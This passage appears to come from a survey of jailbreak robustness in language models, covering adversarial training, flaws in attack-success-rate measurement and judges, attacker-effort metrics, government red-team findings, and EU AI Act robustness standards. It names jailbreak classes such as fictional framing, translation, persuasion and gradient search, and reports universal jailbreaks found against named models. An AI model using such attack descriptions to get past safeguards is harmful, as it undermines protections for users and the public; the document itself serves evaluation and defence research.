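where *f*_θ is the probability the model gives to a reply. If the safe reply is four times as likely as the harmful one under attack, the loss is −log 4, or −1.39. If they are equally likely, it is 0. This is close to the min-max formulation of Madry et al., except that the attacker raises only the first term. The trainer usually adds ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

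Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how the trainer averages the losses. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst weighted average, among all weightings that stay close enough to equal weights. In effect, example *i* gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{L_i/\tau},$$

where τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on hard examples. If four examples have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the last gets 71% of the weight with τ = 1 and 29% with τ = 10. One version learns τ during training and another recomputes it at every step.

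The table gives attack success rates averaged over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and two kinds of automated search.

| Model | No adversarial training | Embedding training | With learned τ | With recomputed τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

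Embedding training clearly helped the two weakest models. The differences in the last two rows are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests. Zero successes on 40 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. For Llama 3 8B, a published model trained with the basic method scored 1.25% and Zhang and colleagues' retrained version scored 6.25%, a gap as large as the differences between methods.

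The model with the 0.0% attack success rate answered only 65% of harmless questions. On Zephyr-7B, adding WARDEN to a different training method lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

It isn't obvious why training on altered embeddings should help against attacks in real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a bound on the error under attacks on the original input for a linear transformer, a much simplified model. The bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. Other methods alter the model's internal states as well. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) does this without choosing a harmful reply as the attack's target, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

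None of this provides the guarantee that a low adversarial loss gives for images. Most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any text, and an attacker who rewrites the whole request may end up far outside the perturbation budget. So a model could resist every change within the budget and still fail against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

### Text scoring, where failure is clear

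Some language models score texts instead of writing replies. Search engines use them to rank passages, and developers use them as reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) pointed out that there is an exact test of whether an attack on such a model succeeds. The attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage outranks the relevant ones, or if a reply that people rejected scores higher than the one they chose.

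Models were trained with a single PGD step on the embeddings, with several kinds of altered text, and with a combination of methods. The table gives attack success rates for reward models, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Training | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
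|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The training barely lowered the success rate of attacks that used swaps proposed by a language model, but it raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 49 to 83. As with a minimum-norm attack on images, measuring the size of the change needed shows a difference that the success rate at one large budget does not. Tamber and colleagues warn that with a smaller budget, the models can seem more robust than they are.

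Robustness to one attack often didn't carry over to another, as Tramèr and Boneh had found for images. Training models that rerank search results on inserted text raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps against them from 97.9% to 100%. The combined training lowered the reward models' average accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

### What an attack success rate counts

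For models that write replies, the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a test has *n* harmful requests and allows up to *K* attempts at each. Let *y*ᵢₜ be the model's reply to attempt *t* at request *q*ᵢ, and let the judge *J* return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common definition as

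$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le K\big].$$

One definition of the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If a test makes ten attempts at each of two requests and one attempt succeeds, the ASR is 50%, although only 5% of the attempts worked. Mazeika and colleagues instead divide by the number of attacked prompts, so papers can use the same name for different quantities.

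An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of attempts, the judge and the model's settings, but the percentage alone shows none of these. Unlike measured robust accuracy for images, which can only be too high, an ASR can be too low if the attack misses real failures or too high if the judge counts failures that aren't real.

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

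$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 60% for 90. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, since the attack itself is the same.

The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate for many. If every request in a test has a probability *p* = 1% of succeeding on each attempt, the ASR after 90 attempts is about 60%. If half the requests have *p* = 2% and the other half can never succeed, the average for one attempt is still 1%, but the ASR after 90 attempts is 42%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a method that estimates how *p* varies between requests and can predict the ASR for 1,000 attempts from 100 samples.

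This variation depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, repeating the same request normally gives the same reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models at various temperatures. With one attempt per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With 49 attempts, it rose with temperature because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

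### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two benchmarks from February 2024 tried to make attack success rates (ASRs) comparable. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers. One neglected setting, the length of the replies, could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases.

HarmBench fixes the length of replies at 512 tokens and the temperature effectively at zero. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and sets aside 100 of the 510 for developing attacks and defences. It also supplies the judge, which is a language model trained on labelled replies, and a separate check for copied text. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack did poorly on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same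 family.

*StrongREJECT* concentrated on the requests and the judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 requests that leading models refused and that had answers a person could check. Many earlier requests were vague, impossible to answer or not really forbidden. Their judge decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the score for a reply that isn't a refusal is

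$$\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where *s* and *c* are the two ratings, and a refusal scores 0. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, while a reply with the lowest rating on both scores 0, just like a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for both their own judge and HarmBench's. Phrase searching also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench's judge and 0.85 for Souly and colleagues' judge.

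They found that the scores were inflated because attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. The model stops refusing but gives a useless answer.

The two benchmarks still define success differently. HarmBench counts harmful code as a success even if it doesn't run, because it tests whether the model tried to comply. This makes it the better measure of whether safety training holds. *StrongREJECT* measures whether the reply would help the attacker, which is closer to the actual danger.

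### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much such choices still matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 harmful requests and used three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a larger Qwen3 model that follows the *StrongREJECT* instructions. The table shows results averaged over the three target models.

| Class of attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | *StrongREJECT* instructions |
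|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rephrasing by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Gradient-guided search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
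| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal but don't help anyone. No judge is always the strictest, since the classifier counted no successes for fictional framing, while the third judge counted 56 in 150.

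They then changed the attempt rules on Vicuna and kept the third judge. At first, rewriting could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of requests, while fictional framing had one attempt and succeeded on 32%. When rewriting had one search of up to five rounds and fictional framing had five attempts, rewriting succeeded on 16% and fictional framing on 66%. Rewriting lost starting points as well as attempts, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the reversal.

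If attempts were independent and all requests were equally hard, the success rate for fictional framing would rise from 32% to about 85%. The actual rise to 66% suggests that some requests resist repeated attempts.

In a third experiment, they sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without an attack, at a common default temperature of 0.8. The ASR was 100% under phrase searching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the *StrongREJECT* instructions. In the main test, with one attempt per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three.

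Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training may make harmful replies rare without ruling them out. But sampling more replies also gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.7% per reply would be enough to reach 50% after 100 replies. A judge that wrongly accepted 0.7% of harmless replies would produce the same result even if no reply were harmful. In an informal reading of the replies, about 42% of the requests had real successes, which suggests that the judge's mistakes explain only part of the result.

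These are small models, two of them from 2023, and Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once. The percentages are a poor guide to current leading models, but the reversals are still good evidence that the ranking of attacks can depend on the test procedure.

### How reliable the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five ways of sending harmful requests to four models. An automated *StrongREJECT* judge had already rated every reply harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and the rest harmless, so only about 22% of the supposed attack successes were real. On average, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

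By contrast, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that *StrongREJECT*'s judge agreed with human labels on 89.5% of replies in one dataset and HarmBench's on 88.3%. Sample selection probably explains much of the difference. The first study left out every reply that its first judge had labeled safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Its results therefore describe performance on difficult cases and don't show that the judges are wrong half the time overall.

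Difficult cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts, though. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 times per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. If a judge reports an ASR of 60% and half of those successes are real, the corrected rate is 30%. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add real ones the judge missed.

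*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judges replies in several steps. The judge first looks for a refusal, then detects and decodes any disguised text. The developers calibrated the judge on 859 human-labelled replies from 12 systems. Agreement between human raters was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.63 on whether it enabled harm and 0.54 on whether it made harm seem legitimate. After measuring agreement, they had a single person label each of the remaining replies. The labelled set contains no examples of two attacks added to the benchmark later, so it can't be used to measure the judge's accuracy on them.

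### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed two conditions from measurement theory in the social sciences. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two ASRs to estimate quantities worth comparing. To check this, a tester has to state what counts as success, which kinds of request matter, and what the attacker may do. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to be a good estimate of its quantity.

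One published comparison that fails the first condition reported success rates of 89% for an attack that varied the model's settings and 31% for a gradient-guided search. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore don't show which attack is more effective.

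The second condition can fail even if the number of attempts is the same. Let α be the true success rate for single attempts, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. For one system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures, so the expected ASR is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

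If people label enough replies from each system to estimate both error rates, a tester can reverse the calculation:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second. The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough for this correction, and jailbreak papers rarely report the judge's performance separately for each model.

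The choice of requests can also make an ASR invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in one collection of supposedly forbidden requests. They judged that complying would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one of them, and considered seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such requests gets a high ASR without doing anything wrong.

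Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing plain requests with the same settings and number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this kind of baseline on Llama 2 7B, with 50 attempts per request at a temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 83%. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts each, had reported 88% for the best method on the same model and below 60% for most of the others. The judges weren't identical, and replies at such a high temperature can be incoherent, so the baseline's judge may have counted some useless replies as successes. Even so, much of the success reported for elaborate attacks may come from the number of attempts.

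## Measuring the attacker's effort against language models, 2024 to 2026

Since jailbreaks usually have no perturbation budget, some researchers instead measure how much the attacker has to spend.

The idea of measuring the attacker's effort comes from classical security, where a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it. A cipher, for example, only has to take more resources to break than any real attacker has.

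Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, applied the work factor to language models. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, the other only on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times as many.

Any measured effort is only an upper bound on the effort required, because someone may later find an easier attack. The distance that a minimum-norm attack finds for an image is an upper bound in the same way.

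Researchers have used four units of effort:

- **Queries** are easy to count, and a provider can limit them. But one query may cost an attacker far more to prepare than another.
- **Computation** puts different automated attacks on one scale, but leaves out human skill.
- **Money** is easy to understand, but depends on prices and on which tools the attacker already has.
- **Expert hours** include human skill, but depend on who the experts are and what access they have.

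### Pricing an attack in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* of them to process *L* tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.4 trillion operations (1.4 TFLOPs) for 100 tokens. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware.

They compared three classes of attack. The cheapest puts the request into ready-made templates, and each step costs

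$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{reply}} + 2N_J L_J,$$

where *M* is the target model and *J* is the judge. The second class adds the cost of another language model that rewrites the request. The third, gradient-guided search, adds the cost of choosing new text:

$$c_{\text{gradient}} = 131 \times 2N_M L_{\text{prompt}} + c_{\text{template}}.$$

The 131 is the sum of 128 trial passes through the target and a gradient calculation counted as three passes. If a template step and a gradient step are counted as equal numbers of queries, the difference in computation is lost.

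### The risk-compute curve

Each attack stops when it succeeds or reaches a step limit. For each limit, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the average computation spent per request and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, which they call the risk. Plotting risk against average computation gives the risk-compute curve.

Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs of compute. The first step succeeds on three of ten requests, and the second succeeds on three of the remaining seven. With a limit of one step, the risk is 30% and the average compute per request is 10 TFLOPs. With a limit of two, the risk is 60% and the average is 17 TFLOPs, because only seven requests needed the second step.

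Compute to 50% risk, one of two numbers that summarise the curve, is the average compute used at the first step limit where at least half the requests have succeeded. In the example, it is 17 TFLOPs. The value is infinite if the risk never reaches 50% within the permitted steps, so an infinite value here means only that ten steps weren't enough.

Average efficiency is meant to measure how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. Its formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average amount of computation. In the example, a curve starting at zero has an area of 4.65, and dividing by 17 gives 0.27, which is an average risk rather than a risk per TFLOP. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must include a second division by the amount of computation, which would give 0.016 here.

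Like the area-based scores for images, this score reduces a whole curve to one number, so it can hide where two curves cross. It also favours attacks that take little effort, since effort is in the denominator.

### Ten models and three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar collection. They used up to ten steps per request and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table shows the HarmBench results for nine of the models. Each cell gives the ASR after ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs. B stands for billion parameters.

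| Model | Templates | Rewriting by a second model | Gradient-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%; 8.2 | 99%; 15.5 | 99%; 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98%; 13.4 | 97%; 33.9 | 81%; 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86%; 21.2 | 98%; 31.3 | 36%; not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83%; 24.5 | 75%; 44.8 | 67%; 189.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100%; 9.2 | 100%; 11.2 | 100%; 59.3 |
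| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 50%; 52.4 | 42%; not reached | 31%; not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference training added | 67%; 40.9 | 75%; 79.9 | 52%; 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning added | 90%; 25.7 | 79%; 72.4 | 54%; 503.6 |

The models ranked almost identically by attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Because some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench, this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two independent benchmarks.

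### How much of the cost is resistance

From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rises twentyfold for gradient-guided search but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives strong protection against gradient-guided search, the more compute-intensive attack, but little against templates.

However, the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes 14 times as much compute. If the compute for a whole gradient step rose by the same factor, a twentyfold rise in total compute would mean only about 1.4 times as many steps, and most of the increase would come from running a larger model.

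The judge changes this estimate because the compute it uses doesn't depend on the target. If the judge accounts for half the compute of a gradient step on the small model, the compute per step rises 7.5-fold and the number of steps 2.7-fold. The true split is hard to recover because the published text lengths don't fit the published totals. The judge has 8 billion parameters and supposedly reads about 2,000 tokens, which would take 32 TFLOPs per call, yet the whole template attack on the smallest model took only 8.2 TFLOPs.

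The judge accounts for nearly all the compute in that template attack. Generating a 250-token reply takes 0.25 TFLOPs on the 0.5B model and 3.5 on the 7B model. If the attack took an average of one or two steps on the small model, it took between 1.5 and 2 times as many on the large one. The gap between the two attacks is therefore much smaller when counted in steps than the gap between 20 and 2.8.

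Some of the larger models' apparent protection is real. After ten steps, the gradient attack's ASR is 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, a much bigger drop than for template attacks. But this comparison can be made without measuring computation.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models that classify text. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models without adversarial training needed a similar number of steps to reach a given attack success rate (ASR), whatever the model's size. Attacking the larger models still took more FLOPs, because each step runs the model and a larger model uses more compute per run. In the older Pythia family, attacks on larger models did need more steps.

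An attacker can also develop attacks on a smaller model and use them against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with gradient attacks, developing them on the 0.5B model and trying them on Qwen3-8B, the tenth model in their study. This saved computation, but the ASR was much lower, at 15% on HarmBench requests and 6% on JailbreakBench requests.

None of these attacks takes enough resources to deter a serious attacker. A complete gradient run on 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. An attacker can also do without the judge and read the replies instead.

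### Safety training with opposite effects

The Qwen3-4B models have the same number of parameters, so differences in compute per token matter much less when comparing them. SafeRL, a version with further safety training, lowered the ASR of rewriting attacks from 98% to 75% and raised the compute they needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. It helped slightly against templates.

The training made the model more vulnerable to gradient-guided search. The ASR rose from 36% to 67%, and the compute needed to reach 50% risk fell from beyond the ten-step limit to 189.0 TFLOPs. The same reversal appeared on JailbreakBench, where the ASR rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training covered attacks in natural language, while gradient search produces unusual strings of text, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

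Among the Tulu 3 models, which come from successive stages of training on one base model, the model was most resistant to all three attacks after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example replies. Preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced that resistance. With templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk fell from 52.4 TFLOPs after supervised fine-tuning to 40.9 after preference training and 25.7 after reinforcement learning. The ASR also shows the decline in resistance, so the compute figures mainly add its size.

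Effort also varies by kind of request, so a single average can misstate what an attacker needs for a particular kind. On SafeRL, reaching 50% risk with templates took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues studied how quickly the computation an attacker needs grows as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. Most of their tasks were classification, such as recognising spam, so an attack succeeded exactly when it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models up to 14 billion.

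Before adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. But attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, for every model family and size.

Adversarial training worked quickly at first. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required much more.

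To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated the attack computation *A* needed for a 2% ASR after the defender had spent *D* on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie near a straight line of slope *s*, so

$$A \approx kD^s,$$

where *k* is a constant. With a slope of 0.5, doubling *D* would raise the computation an attacker needs by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled spending would then succeed more than 2% of the time. With a slope above 1, the defender would gain instead.

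The slope was below 1 for every model size Howe and colleagues studied, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. But the lines for larger models were higher, meaning the attacker needed more computation to overcome the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less computation than attack.

That extrapolation is uncertain because it rests on one form of adversarial training and assumes that the defender's advantage holds when the attack changes. When Howe and colleagues moved the attacker's text from the end of the prompt to the beginning, training against the original version gave no reliable protection at any model size. The slope also shows only which side gains from extra compute, not which side uses less. The defender trains a model once, while the attacker needs compute for each input.

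### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated the cost of attacking commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

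The study tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The price is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Price | Found in 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

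On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the attacks chosen by random search succeeded, compared with 77% of those chosen by the expert. If each test had cost the same, the expert's choices would have cut the testing cost per successful attack about twelvefold, not counting the expert's pay. A dollar figure based on random search can therefore greatly overstate what a skilled attacker would spend on testing.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists, rather than a measured price. A longer search that found nothing would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which might succeed at a lower cost.

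The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the researchers' toolkit, and leaves out the cost of building it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, warns that the figures aren't market prices. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting an attacker's bill. The gap between $58 and $278 is also much less certain than the gap between models with dozens of universal jailbreaks and models with none.

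### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, finding a jailbreak took ten minutes of expert time on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

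The two times measure different work, because the specialists found and applied a publicly known method against the first system but had to invent one for the second. If someone had already published a method for the second system, using it might also have taken minutes. The comparison is good evidence that known attacks had stopped working, but the factor of 40 doesn't measure how much longer an attacker with a working method would need.

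Robustness varied widely among recent systems from different companies, and some still failed against basic, widely available attacks, so the result does not show that models in general became 40 times harder to break. The institute found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes stronger safeguards mainly to developers' work on them.

Protection also varies within a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of test attackers, reported attack times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also found that models with published weights were about 15 times easier to compromise. Users can switch off these models' safeguards, and developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

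Later figures are for cyber misuse. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its rules and its immediate verdicts. Real attackers don't have this access, so they would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

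The $14,000 bound for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a random search that found nothing on the released model, whereas specialists with better access had repeatedly broken earlier versions within hours. The tests differ in access, safeguards and method, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show that surviving a large random search is weak evidence of resistance to skilled people.

Computing time is also a poor substitute for skill. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks at first and on none after further repairs. Yet the institute's specialists found universal jailbreaks in every round.

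Seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 don't form a trend either. The targets and types of misuse differ, and the specialists may have become more skilled. If they have, an unchanged time could mean the safeguards have improved.

Counting expert hours can also leave out a large amount of machine work. In one test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team used a program to send thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, attackers can replace some expert time with computation.

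### When one attacker pays for everyone

An effort score usually measures the work needed for the first success. With a universal jailbreak, later successes can take much less effort, because the same method works on many requests and anyone can reuse it. If one person spends seven hours finding a method and 1,000 people use it, the discovery took about 25 seconds of work per user. If the method becomes public, later attackers don't need to do any of the discovery work.

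This makes finding a universal jailbreak more like finding a flaw in a cipher than guessing the secret key to one person's encrypted files, which wouldn't open anyone else's. The average effort of many attackers is then a poor measure of security, because the easiest method available to any of them can determine how much effort they all need.

A provider can increase the attacker's effort again by blocking an attack method on a model it hosts. The protection depends on how quickly the provider notices the method and how easily attackers can adapt it. Two models that each take seven hours to break may differ greatly in security if one provider repairs the flaw in a day and the other takes a month.

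## Robustness figures in laws, standards and developers' reports, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain AI systems to withstand adversarial examples. It leaves the details, including how to measure robustness, to technical standards, most of which are unfinished.

### Article 15

The EU AI Act's robustness requirement applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. Paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures against these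 threats "where appropriate".

In the Act's terms, robust accuracy is mainly evidence about cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to close the gap between these legal terms and the ones machine-learning researchers use. The gap matters in practice because an image classifier could do well in a provider's tests on blurred and noisy pictures, which would be good evidence under paragraph 4, and still get every attacked picture wrong.

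Article 15 of the EU AI Act specifies no norm, budget, attack or minimum score. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which is where the Act places adversarial examples, so on a strict reading it covers tests with them only as "other relevant performance metrics".

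Article 15(3) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested for, but it requires metrics only for accuracy. Two providers could therefore both comply while reporting robustness figures that aren't comparable.

### Dates and missing standards

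A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply.

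The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original compliance date.

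| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Draft cybersecurity standard goes out for comment |
| 4 August 2026 | Work begins on a separate robustness standard |
| October 2026 | Only one harmonised standard published so far, on quality management |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI built into regulated products |

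In December 2026, then, no provider yet has to comply with Article 15.

The robustness standard is furthest behind. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, refers to a forthcoming standard called "Accuracy and Robustness", part two of the prEN 18229 series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed part two as "Transparency" and included no part on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a new fifth part on robustness. That leaves about 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page schedules eight months for the cybersecurity standard just to get from public comment to publication.

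To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a standard if the earlier round of comments goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The two bodies will then address the comments only in the next version, so the first version may still contain a test that an expert has pointed out uses a weak attack.

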